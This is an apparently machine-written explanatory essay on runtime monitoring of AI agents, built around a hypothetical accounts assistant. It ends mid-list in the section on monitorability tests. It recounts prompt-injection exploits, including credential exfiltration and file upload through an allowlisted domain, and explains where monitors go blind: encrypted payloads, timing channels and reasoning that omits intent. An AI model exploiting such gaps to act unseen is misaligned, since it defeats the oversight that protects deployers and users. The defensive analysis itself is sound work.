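# Runtime monitoring of AI agents and what an observation point can certify about later actions

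## How an agent acts and where it can be observed

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means checking what an agent does while it works, so that a person or a program can step in before it causes harm. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. A monitor observes the agent and gives a verdict on it. It can be a short program, a second language model or a person.

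An agent's payment begins as text inside a model and passes through several programs, often belonging to different companies, before money leaves an account. A monitor's observation point is the stage at which it reads, together with the fields it can read there. The effect is the change in the world that people care about, such as a payment made or a message sent. Most of the difficulty in monitoring agents comes from the steps between the observation point and the effect.

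### The accounts assistant

Take a small company that hands its accounts to an agent. The assistant reads invoices as they arrive, pays them through a tool that the company's bank provides, sends email to suppliers and staff, and runs scripts in a sandbox, a walled-off environment with limited access to files and the network. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works through a similar assistant, and the company's three rules adapt Ray's:

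- Rule A: payments to any one recipient stay within $5,000 a day.
- Rule B: no email with personal data goes to an address off the approved list.
- Rule C: the assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws access.

A program can check rules A and C with exact results if it has accurate data on how much each recipient has received today and whether access is still valid. Checking rule B requires interpreting a text to decide whether it contains personal data. A model or classifier that decides such questions of meaning is called a judge, and it can be wrong.

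### One payment, stage by stage

Suppose the assistant paid a printing firm $3,000 this morning and receives a second invoice from the same firm, for $2,500, after lunch. Paying it today would break rule A.

The invoice enters as part of the model's input, a long text drawn from several sources. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this input is built for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model provider's server writes the system message and sets the order of the opening items. The client program supplies the instructions, the list of tools and then the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their results. Each item has a role that determines its priority, from system at the top through developer and user down to assistant. The deployer, here the company that set the assistant up, can therefore read most of the input, though it wrote only some of it.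 Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item the deployer cannot read.

Outsiders also write part of an agent's input, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions in the material an agent processes so that the model follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. For instance, an invoice might contain an instruction in tiny type to email the staff list to a stranger.

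Attackers can also work through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. According to Anthropic, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user.

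Next the model reasons. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The provider holds the raw text, and according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns it. The deployer gets a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest Claude models, an empty field. Either comes with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness has to pass back unchanged. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also describes a policy of returning only summaries. A deployer who monitors the reasoning of a hosted model from either company can therefore see at most a summary. The raw text is available to anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, such as the one covered in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

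The agent's reasoning leads to a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For the invoice, the call might name the payment function, the printer's account and the sum of $2,500. The deployer can usually read the whole call, and nothing has happened yet. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own". But the call looks harmless on its own, since $2,500 is well under the limit. Only a monitor that also has a record of the morning's payment can detect the breach. A call to run a script can reveal even less, because it may contain only a file name, while the script's commands are in the file.

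Some tools run outside the deployer's systems. Anthropic's servers run web searches, web fetches and code execution for customers who switch these on, and the work is usually finished by the time the deployer's software receives the response. The exceptions are when the loop pauses partway and when the response also calls one of the deployer's own tools. If the company ran its scripts this way, a check in its own harness would usually happen only after the scripts had finished.

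For every other tool, the harness receives the call and acts on it. The deployer controls this stage, either by writing the harness or by configuring one it bought. The harness can hold the whole conversation, the user's permissions and a running total of payments, so it is a natural place for a gate, a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect. Harnesses also carry instructions, which are weaker than gates. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent filing expense receipts whose harness tells the model to flag anything over a hundred dollars, which the model may fail to do. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, argue on these grounds that safety has to come from the platform, which must "enforce what the agent's prompts can only request".

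When the assistant runs a script, the harness starts an operating-system process. A monitor at this level can read which programs start, which files they open and which machines they contact, but this information may not show that a particular connection is a payment. Where the process runs determines who can observe it, and good containment can shut out even the deployer's own security staff. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. The isolation that contains the agent also blocks endpoint security software, which monitors the processes on employees' computers, and companies asked why that software could see nothing inside the virtual machine.

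Sandboxes also have limited coverage. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent in a standard message format, and it can run on the deployer's machine or someone else's. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If the bank's payment tool is an MCP server, even a perfect sandbox around the assistant's scripts does not restrict payments made through that tool.

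The payment request then crosses the network. Since its July 2026 version, the protocol has required requests over the web to give the method and the tool's name in their headers, the labelled lines ahead of the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway, a program that outgoing traffic passes through, can authorize a call from the headers alone. In the maintainers' sample request, the tool's name is in the header and the search term is in the body. A gateway that read only headers could therefore identify a call to the payment function, but not the payee or the amount. That could be enough for rule C, but it is useless for rule A.

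A monitor can correctly identify where data is going and still miss the harm. Cowork's network proxy allowed traffic to a list of approved addresses, which included Anthropic's own because the product cannot work without it. An outside party showed Anthropic an exploit in which a malicious file in the user's folder carried hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token.

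The repair was put there because, as Anthropic explains, a Cowork request looks the same from the server's side as a request from any other client. The bank, which is the remote service at the next stage, is in much the same position. It can read the account, the amount and the company's credentials, and it controls what happens next, but it cannot see the invoice or whatever else led the assistant to pay. The deployer, in turn, cannot see what happens inside the bank. Anthropic also warns that a remote tool's behaviour can change at any time after a customer has approved it, whereas a customer can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version.

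The last stage is the stored result, such as an entry in the bank's ledger, a message in a supplier's inbox, or a file on disk. The tool's owner usually controls the original. The harness receives only a report, perhaps the single word "paid", and that report is the model's only information about the payment. The harness adds the report to the conversation, and the loop starts again with the report as input, including any instructions that someone has planted in it.

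### Watching, blocking and reviewing

An observer may be able to read a stage without being able to stop what happens there. A passive monitor reads the run as it unfolds and raises an alarm, but the action still goes ahead. A gate holds the action until it is approved or rejected. A reviewer reads the record after the action is over.

*Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor that did both of the last two. It was built for AutoGPT, one of the first popular agents. The monitor read the agent's stated thoughts and proposed action, scored them from 0 to 100 for safety, and stopped the test if the score was too low, just before the harness would have touched the internet or the file system. It also ranked suspect behaviour for later human review. When the agent wanted to run a Python file, the monitor received the file's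 contents as well as the call, which addresses the problem of the bare file name described above. Removing the contents made no difference to the scores, but this may mean only that few of the test cases depended on them. The monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs in the test set, and about 18% of its alarms were false. The researchers wrote the 57 bad outputs themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against a determined attacker.

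People can also act as gates. The protocol's current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the design of the interface open. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in effect replacing some blocking with monitoring.

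That trade seems reasonable for edits to code, which a programmer can usually undo. It is a poor one for the accounts assistant, because an alarm raised after the bank has moved the money cannot stop the payment. Steinder and Franke point out that no existing operating-system abstraction distinguishes between operations that can be reversed, those that can be made good afterwards and those that are final. The distinction matters for rules A and B. The company can ask the printer to return $500, but it has no comparable remedy once a stranger has read an employee's medical details. A reviewer who finds that email the next morning can only limit the damage and try to prevent another such email.

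### Three kinds of certificate

A certificate is a statement of what a monitor guarantees about effects, together with the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. People use the word for claims of quite different strength.

The strongest is a proof under stated assumptions. For rule A, let $s$ be the total already paid to a recipient today and $v$ the amount of the proposed payment. The gate allows the payment only if

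$$s + v \le 5{,}000$$

and then adds $v$ to $s$. The total starts each day at zero and no allowed payment can take it past the limit, so it never passes the limit. For the second invoice the sum is $5,500, and the gate refuses. The argument is airtight and rests entirely on its premises. Every payment has to go through the gate, the bank has to pay the amount that the gate approved, and two account numbers belonging to the same printer have to count as one recipient. Ray adds a premise that is easy to overlook, a trusted clock, since otherwise nobody can be sure which day's total a payment belongs to.

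Rule B cannot have a proof of this sort unless someone supplies a judge that never errs. It can have a statistical bound, for example that on average no more than one run in a hundred will contain a forbidden email. (A run is everything from the start of the agent's task to its end.) Ray derives bounds of this type by setting the judge's threshold on a sample of known violations. The main assumption is that later violations resemble those in the sample, which fails when an attacker words an email to fool the judge. A bound can also be true but useless, because a gate that blocks every email satisfies it. A measured success rate is not a bound. Anthropic reports that an automatic approval mode in Claude Code catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. To turn that figure into a guarantee, someone would have to state which actions it came from and why future ones should be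 similar.

Ray reserves the word "certified" for these two cases. Auditors and courts can also use evidence that a past action was in order, such as a record that the gate checked a particular payment, found it within the limit and released it, and that the bank then moved the same sum to the same account. Even very good evidence of this kind may give no assurance about the next payment. An accurate record can also omit why the agent made the request. Anthropic observes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

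All three kinds of certificate make claims about effects, but the monitors behind them read a prompt, a summary of reasoning, a tool call or a network address. Suppose the gate approves an email at 2:01, the user withdraws access at 2:02, and the mail server sends the message at 2:03. The gate's verdict on the call was correct, but the assistant has arguably broken rule C. The interval between approval and effect can be much longer. In Claude Code's planning mode, the user approves a whole course of action before any of it begins, and dozens of tool calls may follow from that one approval. A downstream action is an action or effect that comes at a later stage than the observation point. For any downstream action, the question is when a verdict at one stage settles what happens at another.

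## Stating the rule and checking that a monitor can enforce it

Whether a verdict at one stage is enough to judge an action at another depends partly on the rule. Some rules are impossible for any monitor to enforce, wherever it is placed, and others require a monitor that reads the right fields. To tell these rules apart, computer scientists describe a run as a sequence of events, such as withdrawing access, paying or sending, and treat a rule as the set of runs it permits.

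### Rules that break at a definite moment

A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning after which the rule is broken whatever follows. Write $P$ for the set of permitted runs, $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ events of a run $\sigma$, and $\sigma[..i]\,\tau$ for those events followed by a continuation $\tau$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P.$$

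Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider developed it in the 1980s. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) then used it to identify what a monitor can achieve by watching a program and stopping it in time.

All three of the company's rules are safety properties. For rule A, the morning's $3,000 followed by the afternoon's $2,500 is a bad prefix, because nothing the assistant does afterwards can undo the breach. For rule B, a bad prefix ends with the first forbidden email, even if nobody can tell for certain that it was forbidden. For rule C, a bad prefix ends with the first message sent after the user withdraws access.

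With a liveness property, any finite beginning of a run can still continue into a permitted run. For example, suppose the rule is "The assistant eventually pays every valid invoice." However long an invoice has gone unpaid, the assistant may still pay it later, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property of runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

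Adding a deadline, say 30 days, makes the invoice rule a safety property but does not make it enforceable. The bad event is now the end of the thirtieth day, which a gate cannot prevent. Schneider's example is a promise that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the limit is measured in the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. Under Rule C, the gate can only observe the user withdrawing access, but it can prevent the assistant from sending, which is enough because every bad prefix ends with a send.

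Some requirements cannot be checked from a single run. One example is "outsiders learn nothing about staff health from what the assistant does". Whether an email reveals something depends on what the assistant would have sent if the facts had been different, and one run doesn't show that. According to Schneider, execution monitors cannot enforce such information-flow policies and can at best enforce a stricter rule that implies them. Rule B avoids the problem by forbidding a kind of email instead of a kind of inference, which also makes it narrower.

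### Rules A and C as automata

An automaton is a simple machine whose state changes with each event it reads. One of Schneider's examples, which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, needs only two states. Rule C has the same form, with a flag $r$ that starts at 0. Rule A needs a counter $s_{k,d}$ for each recipient $k$ and day $d$, also starting at 0.

| Rule | Event | Condition | Effect on the automaton |
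|---|---|---|---|
| C | User withdraws access | None | Set $r$ to 1 |
| C | Assistant sends something | $r = 0$ | No change |
| C | Assistant sends something | $r = 1$ | Enter the bad state |
| A | Assistant pays $v$ to $k$ on day $d$ | $s_{k,d} + v \le 5{,}000$ | Add $v$ to $s_{k,d}$ |
| A | Assistant pays $v$ to $k$ on day $d$ | $s_{k,d} + v > 5{,}000$ | Enter the bad state |

Since Ray's trusted clock dates each payment, a new day opens a new counter and nothing ever has to be reset.

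Either automaton becomes a gate when software runs it alongside the agent and blocks any action that would lead to the bad state. Schneider's monitors end the program at that point, while Ray's gate blocks only that action, leaves the automaton's state unchanged and lets the agent continue. After the gate blocks the $2,500 payment to the printer, the counter is still at $3,000, so the assistant could pay $2,000 of the invoice today.

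How well an automaton enforces a rule depends on how its events are defined. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. The assistant can send through its email tool, but also through a script that posts to a website, or through the reference line of a bank transfer, which the payee will read. If the company's definition covers only email, its gate will perfectly enforce a weaker rule than rule C.

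### Soundness and transparency

A gate that refuses every payment never breaks rule A. To exclude such gates, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change runs that already obey the rule.

Under the strict reading of transparency, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, the monitor must pass each action of a permitted run before it processes the next one. Under the looser reading, the monitor may produce a different sequence with the same meaning, for example by closing a file once where the program closed it twice. Ray adopts the strict reading for gates over irreversible actions.

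On that reading, Ray's Theorem 1 gives the exact boundary. Take any rule that permits at least one run. A deterministic gate can enforce it soundly and transparently if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- An automaton with the gate's own resources can recognise the good prefixes, meaning the finite beginnings after which the rule is still intact.

The gate can use only its memory, such as flags and counters, and a fixed set of yes-or-no answers about meaning, which the theorem assumes are correct.

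One direction of the proof builds the gate from an automaton that recognises good prefixes. The gate runs the automaton and refuses exactly the actions that would put it in the bad state. It therefore lets nothing forbidden through and never refuses an action in a permitted run.

Conversely, a gate can be both sound and transparent only if the rule is a safety property. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that is not one. Then some forbidden run $x$ has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of $x$ is also the beginning of a permitted run. If an agent proposes the actions of $x$ one at a time, each action extends the history to the beginning of some permitted run, so a transparent gate must allow it. The gate therefore allows all of $x$, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that deciding at random or substituting one action for another does not avoid this problem.

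The theorem shows that the two automata are all the company needs for rules A and C, if the premises about clocks and account numbers hold. It does not cover rule B when a fallible judge decides what counts as personal data.

### Payments that need a confirmation

Suppose the company adds a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. This is a liveness property, since a missing confirmation could still come later. Ray uses it to distinguish gates from the edit automaton of Ligatti and colleagues, a more powerful monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others.

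An edit automaton can enforce the new rule by withholding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. If the confirmation never arrives, the payment is never made. A gate over irreversible payments has to decide immediately whether to allow each one. It must allow the payment, because a confirmation may still follow and make the run permitted. If no confirmation follows, the rule is broken and the gate cannot reverse the payment.

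The edit automaton's advantage here comes entirely from delaying actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a monitor has to keep in step with a program that might do anything, the ability to suppress and insert actions adds nothing, and the monitor can enforce only safety properties. They consider this strict standard appropriate when a program needs an action to return a value before it can continue. Agents usually work that way. If the confirmation is an email quoting the bank's reference number, a monitor that holds back the payment until it sees the confirmation will wait forever, and so will the agent, because the bank issues no reference number until the payment goes through.

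The company can often get what it wants by requiring confirmation before payment instead of after. The rule "No payment before the finance manager has confirmed it" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with one flag per invoice.

The harness can also rule out the runs in which the confirmation goes missing. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system whose programs have all been edited to close their files before they exit. A monitor there can allow an open file because the program will close it. Similarly, if the harness sends a confirmation after every payment, the gate can let payments through. The guarantee then depends on the harness too, which might crash between the payment and the confirmation.

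### Runs that look the same

The monitors described so far could read everything the rule mentions. Real observation points leave some of it out, which creates a limit that improving the monitor cannot remove.

Let $\text{obs}(e)$ be the part of an event $e$ that the monitor can read. Take two sequences of proposed actions, $\sigma$, which the rule permits, and $\sigma'$, which it forbids, and suppose that they look identical, event by event:

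$$\text{obs}(\sigma) = \text{obs}(\sigma').$$

A deterministic monitor that decides from what it reads must make the same decisions on $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$. If it allows every action, it allows the forbidden $\sigma'$, so it is not sound. If it blocks any action, it also blocks the matching action in $\sigma$, which was permitted, so it is not transparent.

A monitor cannot avoid these failures by deciding at random. If it blocks something in such a sequence with probability $p$, it interferes with the permitted run with probability $p$ and lets the forbidden run through with probability at least $1-p$. The two failure rates for this pair of runs therefore add up to at least one.

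A monitor that can't read attachments can't always tell whether an email breaks Rule B. Suppose the monitor on outgoing email reads the recipient, the text and attachment names, but not the attachments' contents. The assistant drafts a message to an outside auditor, who is not on the approved list, and attaches march_summary.pdf. In one run, the file gives total spending by supplier. In another, a script has merged in the payroll sheet, and the file gives employees' salaries and sick leave. Rule B permits the first email and forbids the second, but the monitor receives the same input both times. It must therefore either allow both emails and leak the payroll data, or block both and keep a permitted summary from the auditor.

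A more capable model in the monitor's place would receive the same characters. It might learn that files called payroll.xlsx are risky, and it could do well on average if names usually match contents. But its accuracy would depend on how the company names its files, and an attacker who can influence the script can choose the name.

Ray isolated this effect in an experiment on 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks. The experiment presented each call to a judge in two versions. The call and the wording of the instruction behind it were identical in both, but in one version the instruction came from the user, who can authorise actions, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which cannot. A judge that reads only the call must score both versions the same, so it can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

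When the judges could also read the source, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and scored both versions equally in the other 108, and a half-billion-parameter model scored both versions equally in every pair. The source field was necessary, but the smaller models made little or no use of it. The pairs were constructed, so these figures do not show how often the judges would be right about real runs.

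The company can solve the attachment problem in several ways. It can move the observation point so that the monitor reads the file. It can let the assistant attach files only from a folder that never holds staff records, which makes the unsafe run impossible. Or it can leave the monitor where it is and adopt a stricter rule about what is visible there, such as a ban on all attachments to addresses off the list. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one too, but forbids some harmless runs. The ban, for example, would stop the assistant from ever sending the auditor an attachment.

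### Observable behaviour

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, turn this limit into a definition. Their subject is agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. An operator writes a contract that names the permitted targets and methods, caps the number of requests and lists where findings may go, and a monitor admits an action only if it fits the contract. A behaviour $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of finite traces, or sequences of events. It is observable if, for all traces $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$,

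$$\text{obs}(\tau_1) = \text{obs}(\tau_2) \;\Rightarrow\; (\tau_1 \in \mathcal{B} \Leftrightarrow \tau_2 \in \mathcal{B}).$$

A rule is observable to a monitor if traces that look the same to the monitor are either all permitted or all forbidden. Rule B is not observable to a monitor that reads only the names of attachments.

Their Theorem 9.7 equates enforceability by a given monitor with being observable and having finite bad prefixes. It looks like a full answer to the question of what a monitor can enforce, but it is conditional on two obligations that someone must prove separately:

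- If the monitor enforces a behaviour, the behaviour is observable and has finite bad prefixes.
- If a behaviour is observable and has finite bad prefixes, the monitor enforces it.

These are the two halves of the equivalence, so the theorem does little more than join them. David and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a schema. They checked it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the check covers only the step from the obligations to the conclusion.

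The first obligation is easier to meet. The argument about identical-looking runs already proves that any rule enforced by a monitor that can only allow or block is observable. Many monitors fail the second obligation. For example, a gate that refuses everything cannot enforce a rule that permits an action, even if the rule is observable. Meeting this obligation usually requires building a monitor for the particular rule and proving that it works, as Ray does for caps and revocation.

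The definition helps explain why David and colleagues exclude payload contents, timing and intent from their guarantee. In their model, a network event records the destination, port, method and size of a request, but not the bytes it carries, so uploading a public brochure and uploading stolen passwords can be the same event. A contract can restrict where a declared class of data may go, but other software has to attach the label. If that software labels the payroll file "supplier totals", the monitor will approve the upload and the proof will still be valid.

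Timing is different because the monitor can observe when each event happens. The assistant could leak one bit with each payment by paying before or after noon, even if the amount and payee are correct. The monitor has the data to detect a pattern, but the contract language has no clause about delays between events. A designer could add one, or remove the signal by releasing all payments at a fixed hour.

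Rules about intent are harder to enforce. Consider the rule "the assistant must not pay an invoice because an attacker told it to". An honest agent and a hijacked one can propose the same payment to the same account, and if everything the monitor reads is identical, no monitor at that point can tell them apart. David and colleagues therefore write their rules about effects. In their example, a hidden instruction on a web page tells a testing agent to send its findings to an outside address. The monitor blocks the request because the address is out of scope, and it would block the same request from an agent that nobody had tampered with. The drawback for the company is that a hijacked assistant that pays a fraudulent invoice for $2,000 may break none of rules A, B and C.

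### Checking a tool before the agent uses it

David and colleagues show that no procedure can correctly decide, for every tool, whether the tool would attempt a forbidden action on some input, as long as tools can be arbitrary programs and the contract forbids at least one action. If the company could decide this by checking each script once, before the assistant can run it, scripts that passed would not need a gate.

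The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. For any program $M$ and input $x$, we can build a tool that ignores its own input, runs $M$ on $x$ and, if $M$ stops, emails the payroll file to a stranger. The tool attempts something forbidden exactly when $M$ stops on $x$, so a procedure that could sort all harmless tools from all harmful ones would also solve the halting problem. For instance, if $M$ searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, certifying the tool as harmless would require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

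This rules out a check that is always right about every tool, but a check can still err only on the side of caution. An over-approximating analysis rejects a tool whenever it cannot exclude a forbidden action. It might, for example, reject every script that can open a network connection or that writes and runs new code. This admits no harmful tools, and rejecting some harmless ones may be acceptable if most of the company's scripts only add up columns of figures.

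Schneider describes another option, proof-carrying code, in which the supplier delivers the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient only has to check the proof, which a machine can do. No general method will find such a proof for every harmless program, but a supplier who wrote the program with the proof in mind may have little trouble finding one.

A gate avoids the halting problem by deciding on each action, such as sending an email, when the script attempts it, so it never has to predict what the script will do. In David and colleagues' system, each decision consists of five tests: whether the target is in scope, whether the action is allowed, whether it is expressly forbidden, whether the budget covers it, and whether any declared data is going to an approved place. If the monitor keeps running totals, the work per action does not grow with the length of the run. All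 of this assumes that the script can act on the world only through the gate.

### Rule languages that remain analysable

The halting problem also arises when checking the rules themselves. A company with hundreds of rules would want to know whether each one can ever fire. For example, someone who meant to block payments once the day's total passed $5,000 might have written a rule that never blocks anything, because it requires the total to be above $5,000 and below $500 at once.

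Ray proves that no algorithm can detect every such dead rule in advance if the language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so an author can write a rule that fires exactly when a given program halts. A gate can still enforce such a rule at run time, one event at a time.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which an algorithm can always answer the question. Its main restrictions are that counters only go up; that each test compares a single counter to a fixed number, with or without the proposed amount added; and that one recipient's record never affects a decision about another recipient.

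Two simplifications then make the analysis finite. First, the analysis can count in whole dollars and treat any total above $5,000 for the printer as $5,001, because the size of the excess doesn't matter. Second, it needs to examine only one recipient, because the same rule applies to each independently, so if any recipient's total can exceed the cap, that one's can too. The memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set, but the running time may grow exponentially.

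Rules A and C fit this language, as do rate limits, quotas and a requirement to log in before opening a file. Small changes can take a rule outside it. For example, if a refund from the printer lowered the day's total, the counter would have to go down. If the assistant could pay a supplier only up to the sum of that supplier's invoices, the gate would have to compare two counters, and Ray points out that such comparisons can restore the power of counters that go down.

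Both of those rules are easy to enforce, and both clearly might fire. But if the rule language lets people combine such features freely, there may be no checker that works for every rule set they could write.

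## Choosing where to place monitors

Even a rule that a gate can enforce in principle needs a monitor that reads the fields the rule depends on in time to act. For rule A, these are the payee, the amount and the day's total. For rule B, they include the text of every attachment. No single stage shows all of this for every route a payment or email can take, so the company has to compare the stages and will probably need to watch more than one.

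### Six places to watch

The table compares six candidate points for the accounts assistant. A "yes" in the fourth column means a gate at that point could still stop the payment or email.

| Point | What a monitor can read | What it misses | Before the effect? | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The invoice, the user's request, earlier tool results | What the model will do with them | Yes, but there is no action to judge yet | The deployer, and the provider for the parts it writes |
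| Reasoning | Plans and reasons that the model writes down | Anything the model does not write down | Yes, if the harness waits for the verdict | The model provider, unless the deployer runs an open-weight model |
| Tool call | Function, payee, amount, recipient, file name | File contents, unless the gate opens the file; what a script does once it starts | Yes | Whoever writes or configures the harness |
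| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, machines contacted | The purpose of an operation; tools that run elsewhere | Yes, if the sensor can refuse an operation | The owner of the machine |
| Network exit | Destination, time and volume of traffic | Under encryption, the method, payee, amount and text | Yes, if all traffic has to pass through it | The owner of the network |
| Remote service's records | Every payment made or email delivered, by any route | The invoice and the assistant's reasons | No | The bank or the mail provider |

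Scripts show why the monitors in the middle rows should be used together. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that picks up a hidden instruction while tidying code and plants a backdoor. A monitor in the application records a successful call to run a script, and a monitor in the operating system records a shell process writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows on its own that anything went wrong.

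Encryption hides even more from a monitor at the network exit. Suppose the company puts a sensor on the line between its office and the internet, and the assistant sends the bank its $2,500 payment over an encrypted web connection. The sensor records the bank's address, the time and the approximate number of bytes. A permitted payment of $2,000 would leave the same record, so no monitor that relies on this record can enforce rule A. The record doesn't even distinguish a payment from a balance enquiry, because encryption also hides the request's method and function name.

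David and colleagues encounter this problem in a contract that allows a testing agent to use only two web request methods, GET and HEAD, which ask a server for information. Sensors in the core of the operating system can limit which machines the agent contacts, but they cannot read the method of an encrypted request. David and colleagues therefore require the monitor to work where the request is readable, such as in a wrapper around the tool, in a web proxy, or at a hook that reads the data before encryption. AgentSight attaches a hook of this kind to the read and write functions of encryption libraries such as OpenSSL and copies the agent's exchanges with its model provider in plain text. To enforce rule A this way, the company would have to extend the hook to bank traffic and add a way to block requests.

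A sensor on an encrypted line can still check a rule that is only about destinations, such as "Scripts never contact the bank," if it can identify which connections come from scripts.

### What written reasoning can warn of

The assistant's reasoning is the earliest point where a monitor might detect what the assistant is about to do and why. It can also reveal hazards that rules A, B and C do not cover. For example, a hijacked assistant that pays a fraudulent $2,000 invoice may write in its reasoning that it is paying because of an instruction in the invoice.

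*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often reveal misbehavior in their written reasoning, with statements such as "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons why written reasoning can be informative.

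One reason to monitor the text a model writes while reasoning is that some reasoning has to be written down. Most current language models are Transformers, which pass each token (a word or piece of a word) up through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can, by default, understand this text, since models learn from human language. But they stress that this is a tendency and that the relevant part of the reasoning may still be missing from the text.

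The other reason is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A monitor can use that reasoning, but nothing forces the model to keep writing it out.

The argument from necessity is strongest for elaborate schemes, such as a long cyberattack that has to avoid detection. It applies less to the accounts assistant, because paying a false invoice or attaching the wrong file takes very little thought. To catch these errors, the company would be relying mostly on the assistant's habit of writing out its reasoning.

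Nonetheless, a monitor can catch many more bad cases when it reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 analysis, reports a test in which models judged 263 cases immediately, without reasoning first. With the threshold set so that 1.5% of harmless cases raised an alarm, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, caught 54% of the bad cases from the actions alone and 99% when it could also read the reasoning. The older GPT-5.5 caught 56% and 99%. The gain depends on how much the monitored agent writes down, so it could be much smaller for an agent that writes less.

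### Why reasoning does not bound what the agent does

A gate on tool calls limits payments because the harness carries out only the calls that the gate releases. No comparable mechanism makes a tool call agree with the reasoning before it. The model can write unsuspicious reasoning about March's invoices and then propose a payment to an unknown recipient, and the harness will process the call as usual. Two runs can share the same reasoning and differ in their actions, so a monitor that reads only reasoning cannot determine whether a run followed a rule about actions.

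Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what produced an action. Korbak and colleagues cite several studies of this, including Anthropic's 2025 measurements of how often models mention what influenced their answers. They conclude that where a task does not require thinking out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety". A suspicious passage is therefore a good reason to hold a payment, but finding none does little to show that the payment is safe to release. The accounts company may not even have the original text, since a hosted model's provider returns at most a summary.

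*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes the evidence needed for a safety case that relies on monitoring a model's written reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one would need evidence that models keep their reasoning readable, and evidence about what they can do without writing any reasoning. If a model could cause the harm in question without written reasoning, even a monitor that perfectly understood what the model wrote could miss it.

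### How researchers measure monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of the agent's behaviour from the agent's reasoning. It distinguishes this from faithfulness, which requires the reasoning text to reflect the model's actual computation. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Likewise, the company needs only enough of the assistant's reasoning to tell whether an outsider's instruction caused the payment.

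Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use three types of test, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes in plain terms:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and check whether the behaviour changes. The monitor then has to detect the corresponding change in the reasoning.
- In a process test, the model solves a problem that has only a few possible routes to the answer, and the monitor has to identify the route.
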